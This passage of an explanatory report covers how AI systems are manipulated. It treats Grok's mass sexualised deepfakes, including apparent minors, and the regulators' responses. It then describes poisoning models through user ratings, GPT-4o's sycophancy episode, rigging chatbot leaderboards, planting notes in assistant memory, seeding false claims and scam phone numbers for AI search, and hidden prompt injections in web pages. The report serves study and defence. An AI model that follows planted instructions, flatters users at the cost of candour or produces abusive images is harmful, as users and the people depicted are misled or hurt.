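The published counts measure different things. Reuters watched requests to Grok for ten minutes on 2 January 2026 and found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis, or about 600 an hour. A separate 24-hour analysis on 5 and 6 January found that Grok produced 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour. That was 84 times the combined figure for five leading deepfake websites, which implies about 80 an hour for those sites. Most of the elevenfold gap between the two Grok figures is probably because the second includes any suggestive image.

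The most widely quoted figure concerns children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The number comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and it is an estimate. The group took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok produced on X over 11 days, counted the sexualised ones that appeared to show children, and scaled up:

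estimated total = 4.6 million × (flagged images ÷ 20,000).

The estimate of 23,000 corresponds to about 100 flagged images. With so few, chance alone could make the estimate about 20% too high or too low, so "at least" is too strong. The group also counted images showing revealing clothing, such as swimwear, as sexualised, so not every flagged picture would meet a legal definition of abuse material. Reviewers also had to judge ages by eye.

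Another non-profit group, AI Forensics, examined 20,000 Grok images from the week after Christmas. It judged that about 400 of them (2%) showed people aged 18 or younger, and that 30 of these were young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. That is 0.15% of its sample, compared with about 0.5% of the other group's sample. The dates and definitions differ, so the results don't contradict each other. Either rate would mean thousands of such images if it held for the full 4.6 million.

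### Restrictions that came in pieces

X first responded by warning users through its safety account in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

On 9 January X limited Grok's public image replies to paying subscribers, but anyone could still alter pictures with the "edit image" feature or through Grok's own website and app. On 14 January the company announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people on X to show them in revealing clothes, but journalists soon found ways in which it still did. In March Grok's website and app restricted image generation to subscribers.

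These measures don't seem to have solved the problem. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images remained on the Grok platform. Reuters found that Grok generated sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Charging for the function might deter casual users and leaves a payment record, but it doesn't help the people depicted.

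### Where the regulators' cases stand

As of early December 2026, neither the UK's communications regulator nor the European Commission had reached a decision on the images.

Ofcom, the UK regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. If X has broken the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By 14 October Ofcom had gathered its evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, let users report it and acted on those reports. It was then deciding whether X had complied. If Ofcom finds grounds to think X has not complied, it must first issue a provisional view and give X a chance to respond. Ofcom can't investigate the creation of illegal images within the standalone Grok service, because the Act only partly covers chatbots. It did obtain some restrictions on that service through discussions with the company,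 including a block on pornographic image generation for people with UK internet addresses.

The European Commission opened its case in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that a platform shouldn't be free to leave an integrated service out of its assessment. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* explains that the Commission's separate €120 million fine against X concerns transparency rules, so it is not a penalty for the images.

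Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok deepfakes had broken the country's privacy law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). In the EU, a ban on AI tools that undress people without consent took effect on 2 December. Vergnolle doubts that another rule will help much if regulators don't enforce existing ones.

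### Who caused what

| Case | Users | Operator's instructions and design | Live context | Missing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Shared the echo command on 4chan and dictated abuse | An echo function of unknown origin | The message Tay was answering; little evidence of lasting learning | No effective check on repeated text |
| Grok, May 2025 | Asked ordinary questions | An unauthorised change to the prompt, the main cause | Largely irrelevant | A review process that one person could bypass |
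| Grok, July 2025 | Posted hateful messages and provoked the bot | Instructions to match a thread's tone and risk offence, a major cause by xAI's account | Supplied hateful posts for Grok to imitate | Failure to catch the changed instructions or block the replies |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | Asked for sexualised images in huge numbers | A public function for altering other people's photos | Supplied the photos | No effective block at first, then partial ones |

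The attack on Tay was partly coordinated, in that people shared a method on a public board and then used it together. Coordination mainly explains the volume of abuse. The method took one phrase and no technical skill, so one person could have produced the same tweets more slowly. If Microsoft had removed the echo function, the same crowd would have had only the random provocation that, by Thomas's account, had achieved little in the previous six hours.

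Microsoft had some reason to be surprised, because XiaoIce, its earlier chatbot in China, had 40 million users and no comparable scandal. But Tay gave nearly identical replies rejecting Gamergate, an online harassment campaign aimed largely at women in the games industry. Thomas attributed these replies to a rule against trolling, while The Washington Post suggested that staff might have stepped in during the day. If Thomas is right, Microsoft expected trolls but prepared for the wrong topics. Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom Gamergate had targeted and Tay had insulted at another user's prompting, argued that designers should always ask how someone could use a product to hurt people.

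Microsoft's first statement mentioned only the users' behaviour, but the company later said it took full responsibility for failing to foresee the problem. Tay's successor, Zo, avoided politics and religion and would leave a conversation if someone kept pressing. This made the chatbot harder to abuse but also duller.

The excuse is weaker for Grok because by 2025 every developer of a public chatbot could have known about Tay, and the undressing requests had been appearing for about seven months before they became a mass trend. The people making those requests were also using the product as X offered it. They are responsible for what they did to the people in the photos, and X was right to threaten them with consequences. But in making that threat, X did not address its own decision to offer a tool that would alter a stranger's photo and publish the result. Punishing users one at a time is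 also slow when the system can produce thousands of images an hour.

Vergnolle argues that the company behind Grok removed guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The evidence for that motive is incomplete. She cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and some of her other evidence comes from allegations in undecided lawsuits. Whatever the motive, the company was able to restrict the standalone service once Ofcom pressed it. Those restrictions may fail in some cases, as the earlier ones did, but the company could presumably have introduced some of them before Christmas.

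## Manipulation through user ratings and stored memory

Tay may have learned very little from the people who abused it, but many newer assistants learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can change the answers everyone gets. Outsiders can also try to write to the memory of an individual user's assistant, which requires no training.

### How a thumbs-up becomes a training signal

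The developer stores a user's rating with the conversation and may use it in a later round of post-training, so a single click has no immediate effect. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reinforcement learning step combines several scores, called reward signals, for qualities such as an answer's correctness, safety and popularity with users.

Suppose a developer scores each answer by the share of its ratings that are thumbs-up. Honest users give a thumbs-up to a correct answer 80% of the time and to a false one 20% of the time. Ten people then agree to give the false answer five thumbs-up each.

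Suppose a group adds 50 thumbs-up to a false answer that has 20% approval from honest users. If the question is rare and the false answer has only 10 honest ratings, its approval rises to 52/60, or 87%, and it overtakes the correct answer. If the question is common and the false answer has 10,000 honest ratings, its approval rises only to 2,050/10,050, or 20.4%. With n honest ratings, the group needs more than 3n thumbs-up to push the false answer past 80%, which is about 30 for the rare question and 30,000 for the common one.

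The numbers in this example are invented, and the example simplifies how real systems work. A developer usually trains a model on all the ratings together, so ratings on one question also affect the model's answers to similar questions. Honest ratings of those answers might outweigh the false ratings, or the model might repeat the falsehood in those answers too.

### Planting falsehoods with ratings alone

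In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what an ordinary user could do with ratings. Such a user chooses the question and the rating but can't write the answer, so they first have to get the model to produce the falsehood. The researchers asked the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and rewarded it when it picked the false one. They wanted both to be about equally likely, because a user can't reward an answer that never appears, and rewarding one that always appears teaches the model little.

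The researchers checked this first step on GPT-5, which gave the false answer 43% of the time, but they did not train GPT-5. In the main experiments, they trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback data. They then asked it about the same subjects without the instruction to choose at random.

| Planted behaviour | Share of two-option questions | Share of open answers |
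|---|---|---|
| Claims that a made-up animal, the "wag", exists | 65% (5% before) | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | No clear effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

The right-hand column matters more because people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. For the animal and the news, the model went back to its original answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of open answers. The figure was 93% when the researchers wrote the training answers themselves, so the training method can teach false facts, but the attack was much weaker when the attacker had only an ordinary user's powers.

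The code result is more worrying. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a tendency a model already has than to overwrite its knowledge. A programmer might well miss the change, because the code still works, and the model's scores on a general knowledge test barely moved.

Diluting the poisoned ratings with honest ones offered little protection in the two-option test. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Souly and colleagues similarly found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

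The training method may also matter. The main results come from KTO, which uses individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Hillel and colleagues also tried DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and describe the effects as comparable. But their figures for DPO, 11% on two-option questions and 5% in open answers, look much weaker.

The researchers did all of this using simulated feedback logs. They tested no defences, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate.

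Developers can defend against this by limiting how many ratings count from each account. If only five counted per account in each training round, an attacker would need 40 accounts to submit 200 poisoned ratings in one round. That would stop a casual user acting alone, but probably not an organised group.

A developer could also look for unusual patterns, such as a burst of praise for answers on an obscure subject, or ratings from conversations in which the user dictated the answer. But attackers can vary their wording, and in the experiments a mixture of wordings worked slightly better than a single one in open answers. Waiting a few weeks before training on new ratings would give staff time to find such patterns, but it would also delay fixes for genuine faults that users report.

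### Damage from honest ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, meaning too eager to please users at the expense of candour. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI did not mention an attack in either of its accounts of the episode.

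The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality has a weight of 0.9 and approval 0.1, the totals are

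candid: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78
flattering: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63

With equal weights, the candid answer gets 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75, so training now favours flattery, even though users rated honestly and their tastes haven't changed.

OpenAI missed the problem in testing partly because its tests also relied on user ratings. Before launch, the company gave the new model to a small number of users and measured, among other things, how they rated it. The users liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched it anyway. The company later called this the wrong decision.

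The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was much easier than removing bad text from a pretrained model because OpenAI still had the earlier version.

The ratings' share of the damage is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said each change "may have played a part". It did not publish a comparison that removed only the rating signal. Still, OpenAI identified a plausible way for honest ratings to cause harm on a very large scale.

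Limits on suspicious accounts would not have helped here. OpenAI instead promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user statistics looked good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is harder to measure than clicks.

### Rigged votes in model rankings

Public rankings of chatbots also depend on users' preferences. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry formula,

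P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b),

where a and b are the two models' scores. A rigged vote doesn't change any model, but it can affect which model people choose, and a high rank brings publicity and money.

Voting-based leaderboards hide models' names to prevent favouritism. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that a simple program could recognise a chosen model's answers from the words they contained with more than 95% accuracy. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) reports a similar weakness for image models, which could be identified with about 85% accuracy at a cost of roughly $5.40 per image.

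Huang and colleagues used past votes to simulate an attacker who voted only when the target model appeared. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to enter about 206,000 prompts to cast them because most pairs did not include that model. A limit on prompts per account would make this attack much harder.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient method, in which the attacker can use almost every pair of models. If model A ranks just below model B, a vote for some third model over B lowers B's score and can let A pass. In a simulation based on 1.7 million real votes, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 places when the attacker voted only on pairs that included it. The simulation assumed the attacker always knew which models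 were answering. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the average gain was 3 to 5 places.

An attacker may be able to raise a model's ranking without voting dishonestly. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) took about 100,000 public votes on 55 models and added copies of real votes from languages in which a chosen model did well. Extra Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. Submitting copies of other models that lost to the favoured model but beat its rivals also raised some models by up to 15 places. Combining the two methods raised one model by 45 places, but only 9 of the 55 rose by more than 10.

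The number of rigged votes needed grew roughly in line with the total number of votes on the leaderboard. In the smaller dataset, 2,000 rigged votes could move many models up two or three places. On LMArena's text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, the same proportion would be about 100,000 votes. This is only a rough guide, because a model just below a cluster of models with similar scores is much easier to move up.

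Some rankings are fragile even without an attack. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model. The researchers used the whole dataset to choose those two votes, so two dishonest voters couldn't necessarily do the same. But the result shows that first place means little when the scores are nearly equal.

Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to rig their leaderboard when Huang and colleagues published their study. The operators already used bot detection and rate limits, and were adding a login and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop automated voting. If the site had no defences, the main cost of the attack would have been about $440 to train the program that recognises the model.

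Anomaly checks help against careless attackers. Min and colleagues found that suspending accounts that kept repeating the same choice removed 80% of one attack's gain. But when attackers using another method cast about a fifth of their votes normally, detection fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its gain. Discarding votes that disagreed strongly with past results still left the researchers' best attacks with a gain of six places or more. Such a filter would also remove some honest minority opinions.

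Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a flood of Hungarian questions counts for less. They also tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. With this formula, the largest gain from submitting copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

### What an assistant remembers

An assistant's memory can contain a user's preferences, details of past projects and standing instructions, such as a request to cite sources. In later conversations, the software adds saved notes to the text the model receives. The model usually treats them as trustworthy background because they are supposed to come from the user. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) points out that a false note can therefore affect every request that recalls it for as long as it exists.

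According to Microsoft, an outsider can write to an assistant's memory through a pre-filled link, an instruction hidden in a page, or a prompt that the user is persuaded to paste in. The stored text may not affect the assistant's responses until much later. *MEMORY Wins All* describes an attack in which a document causes an assistant to store an invented fact about the user, which goes unused until a relevant conversation.

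*MemoryDojo* (2026) tested poisoned notes over many sessions, with large amounts of new material entering memory before and after the attack. A single poisoned item could still affect later sessions, but the results varied substantially between memory systems. Some systems are probably much safer than others, so a successful attack on one is weak evidence about assistants in general.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

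Microsoft's February 2026 study is evidence that businesses are trying this on the public. Microsoft calls the practice "AI recommendation poisoning". The 50 prompts described in the first section came from 31 real companies across 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. One was a security company. The most aggressive prompts tried to save whole passages of marketing copy to the assistant's memory.

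Ready-made software helps explain why so many companies used these buttons. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add the buttons to a website and promise more mentions in AI answers. (The next section covers the wider business of optimising pages for AI search.) Some of the companies may have considered the buttons ordinary marketing, but a reader who clicks "Summarize with AI" has not agreed to let the site influence the AI's later advice.

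The study counted prompts in links in emails. It did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or how often a saved note changed a recommendation. The count would miss buttons that appeared only on websites, so there could have been many more attempts. Even so, few may have succeeded, since several reported attacks no longer worked on Microsoft's Copilot.

Microsoft suggests that the practice is "already widespread", but 50 prompts are not enough to establish that. Researchers could fairly test the practice's effect by clicking the buttons in one of two groups of similar accounts, asking the same questions from both groups and comparing the recommendations over several weeks.

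If the note does work, it creates another risk. Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a website might also trust the comments on it. A company could then unintentionally give extra weight to unchecked posts by strangers.

### Keeping bad notes out of memory

Microsoft recommends that users regularly review their saved notes, check where an AI link leads before clicking, and ask the assistant to explain a surprising recommendation. Users who review their notes may still miss a planted one, because a note calling a real company a good source may look like something they saved themselves.

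Asking for confirmation before saving would catch more, if the user sees the exact note and where it came from. A plain "yes" is weak evidence of consent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes documents that instruct the AI system to treat the user's agreement to something else as permission to save a note. A separate confirmation box outside the conversation would be harder to exploit in this way.

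*Hidden in Memory* (2026) sets out a stricter rule, under which the assistant saves something only if a message the user typed explicitly asks for it. This should block many instructions hidden in documents, if the model follows the rule reliably. If a link has filled in the request, the software would have to label the text as coming from the link or refuse to save anything based on it.

Another option is to check each note before storing it. *MemSentry* (2026) proposes a filter that accepts harmless notes, sends security-related ones for review and quarantines suspected attacks. The paper tests the filter on scenarios generated by GPT-4, of which 40% were harmless, 30% sensitive and 30% malicious. Real memory traffic probably contains far fewer attacks, so even with a low rate of false alarms, most quarantined notes could be harmless. Promotional notes are also hard to classify, because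 some users want their assistant to remember a favourite shop.

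## Planting text where AI search will find it

A false sentence on a web page can mislead anyone whose question leads an AI system to that page, while a false note in an assistant's memory misleads one user. The person who writes the false sentence needs no access to the AI system.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose someone asks an AI search tool for the best Mexican restaurant near Austin. The language model turns the question into one or more search queries. For each query, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages with a short extract from each, typically about 25 words. The tool may work from these extracts alone, or it may fetch the pages and cut them into passages. It selects the passages that seem most useful, and the model writes an answer from them with links to some of the pages.

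Planted text can drop out at any of these steps, but getting it through is still much faster and easier than changing a model. By the earlier estimate, somebody who wanted 250 comments in a training set would have to try about 190,000 pages and then wait for a developer to train a new model. Somebody who wants to change a search answer may need only one comment on the right page, and can check whether it worked by asking the question a day or two later.

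For an attacker, the hard part seems to be finding the right page to plant text on. A deep-research agent writes its own search queries, which change from run to run, so an outsider can't know them in advance. In the deep-research study introduced in the first section, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this unpredictability protects the agents.

### The same few pages

The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included cancelling Amazon Prime, brunch in Detroit, cryptocurrency and dating apps for divorced men over 50. The set consisted of 16 original questions and ten rephrasings of each, written by a language model.

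For every page that the public can write on, such as a Reddit thread or a YouTube page, they calculated

recurrence = questions on the topic for which the agent retrieved the page ÷ all questions on the topic.

The researchers called a page "recurring" if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions on a topic. Each agent retrieved recurring public pages in at least 10 of the 11 topics, with totals of 163 for STORM, 54 for Co-STORM and 40 for OmniThink. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 wordings of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. The topic with the most recurring public pages was cancelling a Comcast Xfinity contract. Weight-loss supplements had almost none, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominate the results.

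The overlap is less surprising than it first sounds, because two questions out of 11 is a low bar and different wordings of one question should bring up some of the same pages. It still undermines the idea that unpredictable queries keep an agent safe, because an attacker doesn't need to guess the wording if most wordings lead to the same thread. The agents also overlapped with one another. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 of their 181 recurring pages, which makes sense because all three agents got Google results through the same service.

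### What thirteen words did

In the 13-word test described in the first section, Zhang and colleagues altered the search extract of the public page an agent had retrieved most often on a topic. One Co-STORM report then recommended a non-existent Mexican restaurant in Austin alongside real ones and linked to a Reddit thread as its source.

The table repeats the Co-STORM figures for comparison and adds those for the other two agents.

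| Agent | Altered page returned | Altered page cited | Invented name in report | Cited, if returned | Named, if returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 100% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 72.5% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 60.0% | 37.8% |

The "if returned" columns count only the runs in which the search returned the altered page, while the others count all runs. An agent can cite the page without naming the invented product because the rest of the extract is genuine. The study's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but those figures come from the "named, if returned" column. Across all runs, the agents named the invented product in 22–37% of reports.

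OmniThink may have been least affected because it keeps only the three passages closest to each section of its report, while Co-STORM takes in nearly every extract it receives. Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the share of all reports that named the product to 33–46%.

The results also varied by subject. When the search returned the altered page, the agents named an invented roadside assistance company in 45 to 100% of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in 0 to 30%. The researchers suspect that the model is more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. These percentages are rough because each topic had few questions. In a separate test on the Xfinity questions, planted text of about 8 words got the invented service into 15 to 43% of reports, and about 21 words got it into 50 to 100%, again counting only runs in which the search returned the page.

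Adding the words directly to the search extract makes the attack easier than it would be in practice. A person who comments on a Reddit thread doesn't choose which 25 words the search engine displays. Reddit blocks the simple page requests that these agents make, so the extract is normally all they see of a thread. If the comment appeared in the extract half the time, for example, Co-STORM's 31% would fall to about 15%, though nobody measured the actual frequency.

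The researchers therefore ran a second version in which the agents received whole Reddit threads from an archive. They added about 130 words to the end of three threads per topic, where an agent is most likely to cut the text off. The planted words made up 0.5 to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. The agents still named the product in 30 to 53% of the runs in which they received an altered thread, and in 18 to 31% of all runs. This version is better evidence of what a comment can do, at least against a system that reads full threads.

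### What about commercial systems?

All of these tests were simulated. A program between each agent and the search service added the planted text to real search results. The researchers couldn't do this with OpenAI's or Google's research agents, which run their searches on the companies' own servers. Testing those agents would have meant publishing false claims on the live web, which the researchers considered unethical.

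The researchers could only examine which sources the commercial agents cited. On the same 176 questions, 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations were to user-generated content, and it cited 102 such pages for more than one question on a topic. Only 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations were to user-generated content. Gemini therefore looks exposed to the attack. OpenAI's agent looks much less exposed, though it may have read public pages that it didn't cite.

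That result is hard to reconcile with an industry analysis cited in the study, which found that Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Perplexity, another AI search service. Two products from one company can evidently use very different sources, so a finding about ChatGPT's ordinary search may not apply to its research agent. The open-source agents also used GPT-4o-mini to write their reports, and newer models may be harder to manipulate.

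### Invented champions and companies

Journalists and marketers have tested real AI products with false claims. Thomas Germain ran two such tests, including the hot dog article described in the first section. In the other, he invented a ranking of traffic cops who are good at hula-hooping. When the host of the Scientific American podcast looked it up while interviewing him, Google's AI Overview described two of the imaginary officers and their tricks.

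A Business Insider reporter, Katie Notopoulos, then published her own hot dog ranking with herself in first place, but the chatbot still ranked Germain first. He thinks this was mainly because other pages now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. An AI search tool that counts mentions of a claim without checking whether they endorse it could treat a correction as support.

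Germain's page had no competition at first because nobody else had written about journalists eating hot dogs. A fake product, however, has to compete with real ones. According to Marketplace, ChatGPT recommended a researcher's made-up deodorant ahead of real brands, but one success doesn't establish how often the trick would work.

ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* describes a larger test by Fractl, a digital marketing agency, which placed an invented company among five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended the fake company in 94 to 100% of runs, and two did so less often or added caveats. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model tested, consistently explained that it couldn't verify the company and left it out.

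Fractl reported much higher rates than Zhang and colleagues, but its test was easier for the attacker. Every run included the fake company as one of only six, whereas the research agents had to pick up a single sentence from a much larger body of text. Fractl's industry also benefits when companies worry about their place in AI answers. Still, the one model that declined is encouraging because it suggests that a model can look for evidence that a company exists before recommending it.

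A second Fractl study found that about half of the recommended brands changed when researchers asked the same question twice on several major platforms. A before-and-after screenshot is therefore weak evidence that planted text worked. A fair test needs many runs with the text and many without it.

### Where marketing becomes deception

Businesses have strong reasons to influence AI search answers. Doing so is usually called generative engine optimisation (GEO) or answer engine optimisation (AEO), after search engine optimisation (SEO), which aims to make pages rank well in search results. Aggarwal and others, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that authoritative language, quotations, statistics and citations can affect whether a source appears in an AI answer.

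Writing text for AI search to find is often harmless. A restaurant that puts its opening hours in plain text on its own website makes AI answers more accurate. The practice becomes deceptive when a business invents facts or hides who is speaking, for example by posing as a satisfied customer on a forum. Such a post can deceive even if what it says about the business is true, because readers give a customer's praise more weight than a seller's.

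Lists in which a company ranks itself first fall somewhere in between. Germain told Scientific American about a study in which ChatGPT cited such a list for roughly 44% of "best product" questions. A visitor to the company's website can see who wrote the list and discount it. An AI answer may repeat the ranking without identifying its author, so ordinary self-promotion can become misleading even if the company disguised nothing. The search tool's developer is partly responsible for this and could fix it by having the answer name the author.

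In June 2026, moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, accused sellers of peptides and hormone replacement therapy of secretly promoting their products there to influence chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) reports that the moderators banned new standalone posts on both subjects and moved the discussion to weekly threads. This also limits where patients with honest questions can post. The accusation rests on the moderators' own observations, although 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* says that Wikipedia editors have also noticed floods of promotional material.

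Zhang and colleagues used their simulation to estimate the possible effect of such posts. They adapted 460 questions from supplement forums, mostly about substances with little good evidence, and planted a recommendation for a compound that doesn't exist. The search returned the planted text to Co-STORM for 99 questions, and the compound appeared in 46 reports, or 10% of the total. The rate was lower than in the main experiment, probably because the questions were more varied. It would still be high for a made-up drug, particularly because the person asking may be about to take it.

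### False customer-service numbers

Fraudsters have more direct ways to make money from AI search. In September 2026 the firm Vigilance Security described a campaign it calls Dark Sourcery. The fraudsters publish posts, PDFs, reviews and fake help pages containing false contact details for well-known companies, according to IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*. A customer who asks a chatbot how to contact an airline may get the fraudsters' phone number without seeing the page it came from.

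Vigilance Security counted 374 targeted companies, including Delta, Lufthansa, Chase and Airbnb. The fraudsters used these companies' names but did not break into their systems. IlSoftware.it notes that the firm's count is not an independent census. The count also doesn't mean that chatbots gave out false numbers for all 374 companies.

The researchers called some of the numbers. The people who answered offered help with a flight booking or bank account, and the conversation could then turn to the caller's card details, according to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* describes other cases in which the call centre provides a real service but charges far more than the official price.

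The fraudsters put their text on university and government websites, forums and social networks. Spreading one number across many kinds of site makes it look confirmed, and its appearance on better-known sites makes it seem more credible. Globes reports that thousands of new posts appear each day and that AI systems can still find archived copies after a site deletes the original.

Aurascape, another security firm, noticed the method before Vigilance Security and published a report on false airline support numbers in December 2025. Gizmodo mentions that such numbers appeared in Perplexity and AI Overviews. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* describes a Las Vegas property developer who asked Google's AI for a cruise line's phone number, gave his card details to the person who answered and found fraudulent charges the next morning. His case is one of the few in which planted text seems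 to have cost a particular person money, though the blog doesn't trace the number to its source page. The number of Dark Sourcery's victims is unknown.

When the researchers reported their findings, Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was outside the scope of its programme that pays people for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed the report because it couldn't reproduce the results, pointing out that a model's answers vary from one query to the next, according to Globes. A better response would be to repeat the question many times and measure how often the false number appears, because an error in one answer in twenty can still reach a lot of people.

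Chatbots also often give bad shopping advice where nobody has shown that anyone planted text for an AI system. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots about 151 brands. Risky shopping sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper away. Some of those sites may have been built for ordinary search engines or careless shoppers, so the figures measure how well chatbots screen their sources rather than how many people are trying to manipulate them.

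### Instructions hidden in web pages

The planted text described so far relies on the model accepting a claim as true. An indirect prompt injection instead contains an instruction, such as to recommend a product or to send somebody's data to another address. The instruction can be invisible to human visitors because web pages contain text that browsers never display, including programmers' comments and descriptions meant for search engines. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports hidden instructions in both places. A program that passes this text to a model may pass on the instructions too.

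The possible harm depends on what the system can do. A chatbot that only summarises pages can give a bad summary, but an agent with access to a user's email or files could leak or delete them.

Google searched Common Crawl for prompt injections. According to SecurityWeek, its staff looked for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. Google's early experiments had produced many false alarms because research papers and security blogs quote prompt injections to explain them.

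The genuine prompt injections Google found on websites included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search optimisation, helpful guidance for AI readers and some malicious instructions. One kind of malicious instruction would have deleted all the files on a user's computer if an assistant had obeyed it, but Google thought it was unlikely to succeed. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the company as saying that it mostly found individual website authors who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks.

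The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That could be an increase from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200, so the percentage is poor evidence of how common the attacks are. The security company Forcepoint also found similar instructions on several websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found a sophisticated coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security.

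Google left social media for a separate study, and Common Crawl also misses other places. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) notes that the archive finds pages through links, site maps and news feeds, so it may not include servers that nothing links to. Its researchers searched part of the October 2025 archive and added 3,346 records from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. Each of those records contained at least one sign of a prompt injection, and the researchers checked such candidates extensively before accepting any as genuine.

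Both scans count instructions on pages. Finding out how many of them work would require feeding the pages to the assistants people use and recording which instructions each one follows. The results would quickly go out of date because developers keep changing their defences. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

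### What the defences cost

The simplest defence against planted comments is to stop using pages that anyone can write on. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM by blocking eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The agent did not search for replacements, so it used an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports had 12.9 citations instead of 14.9.

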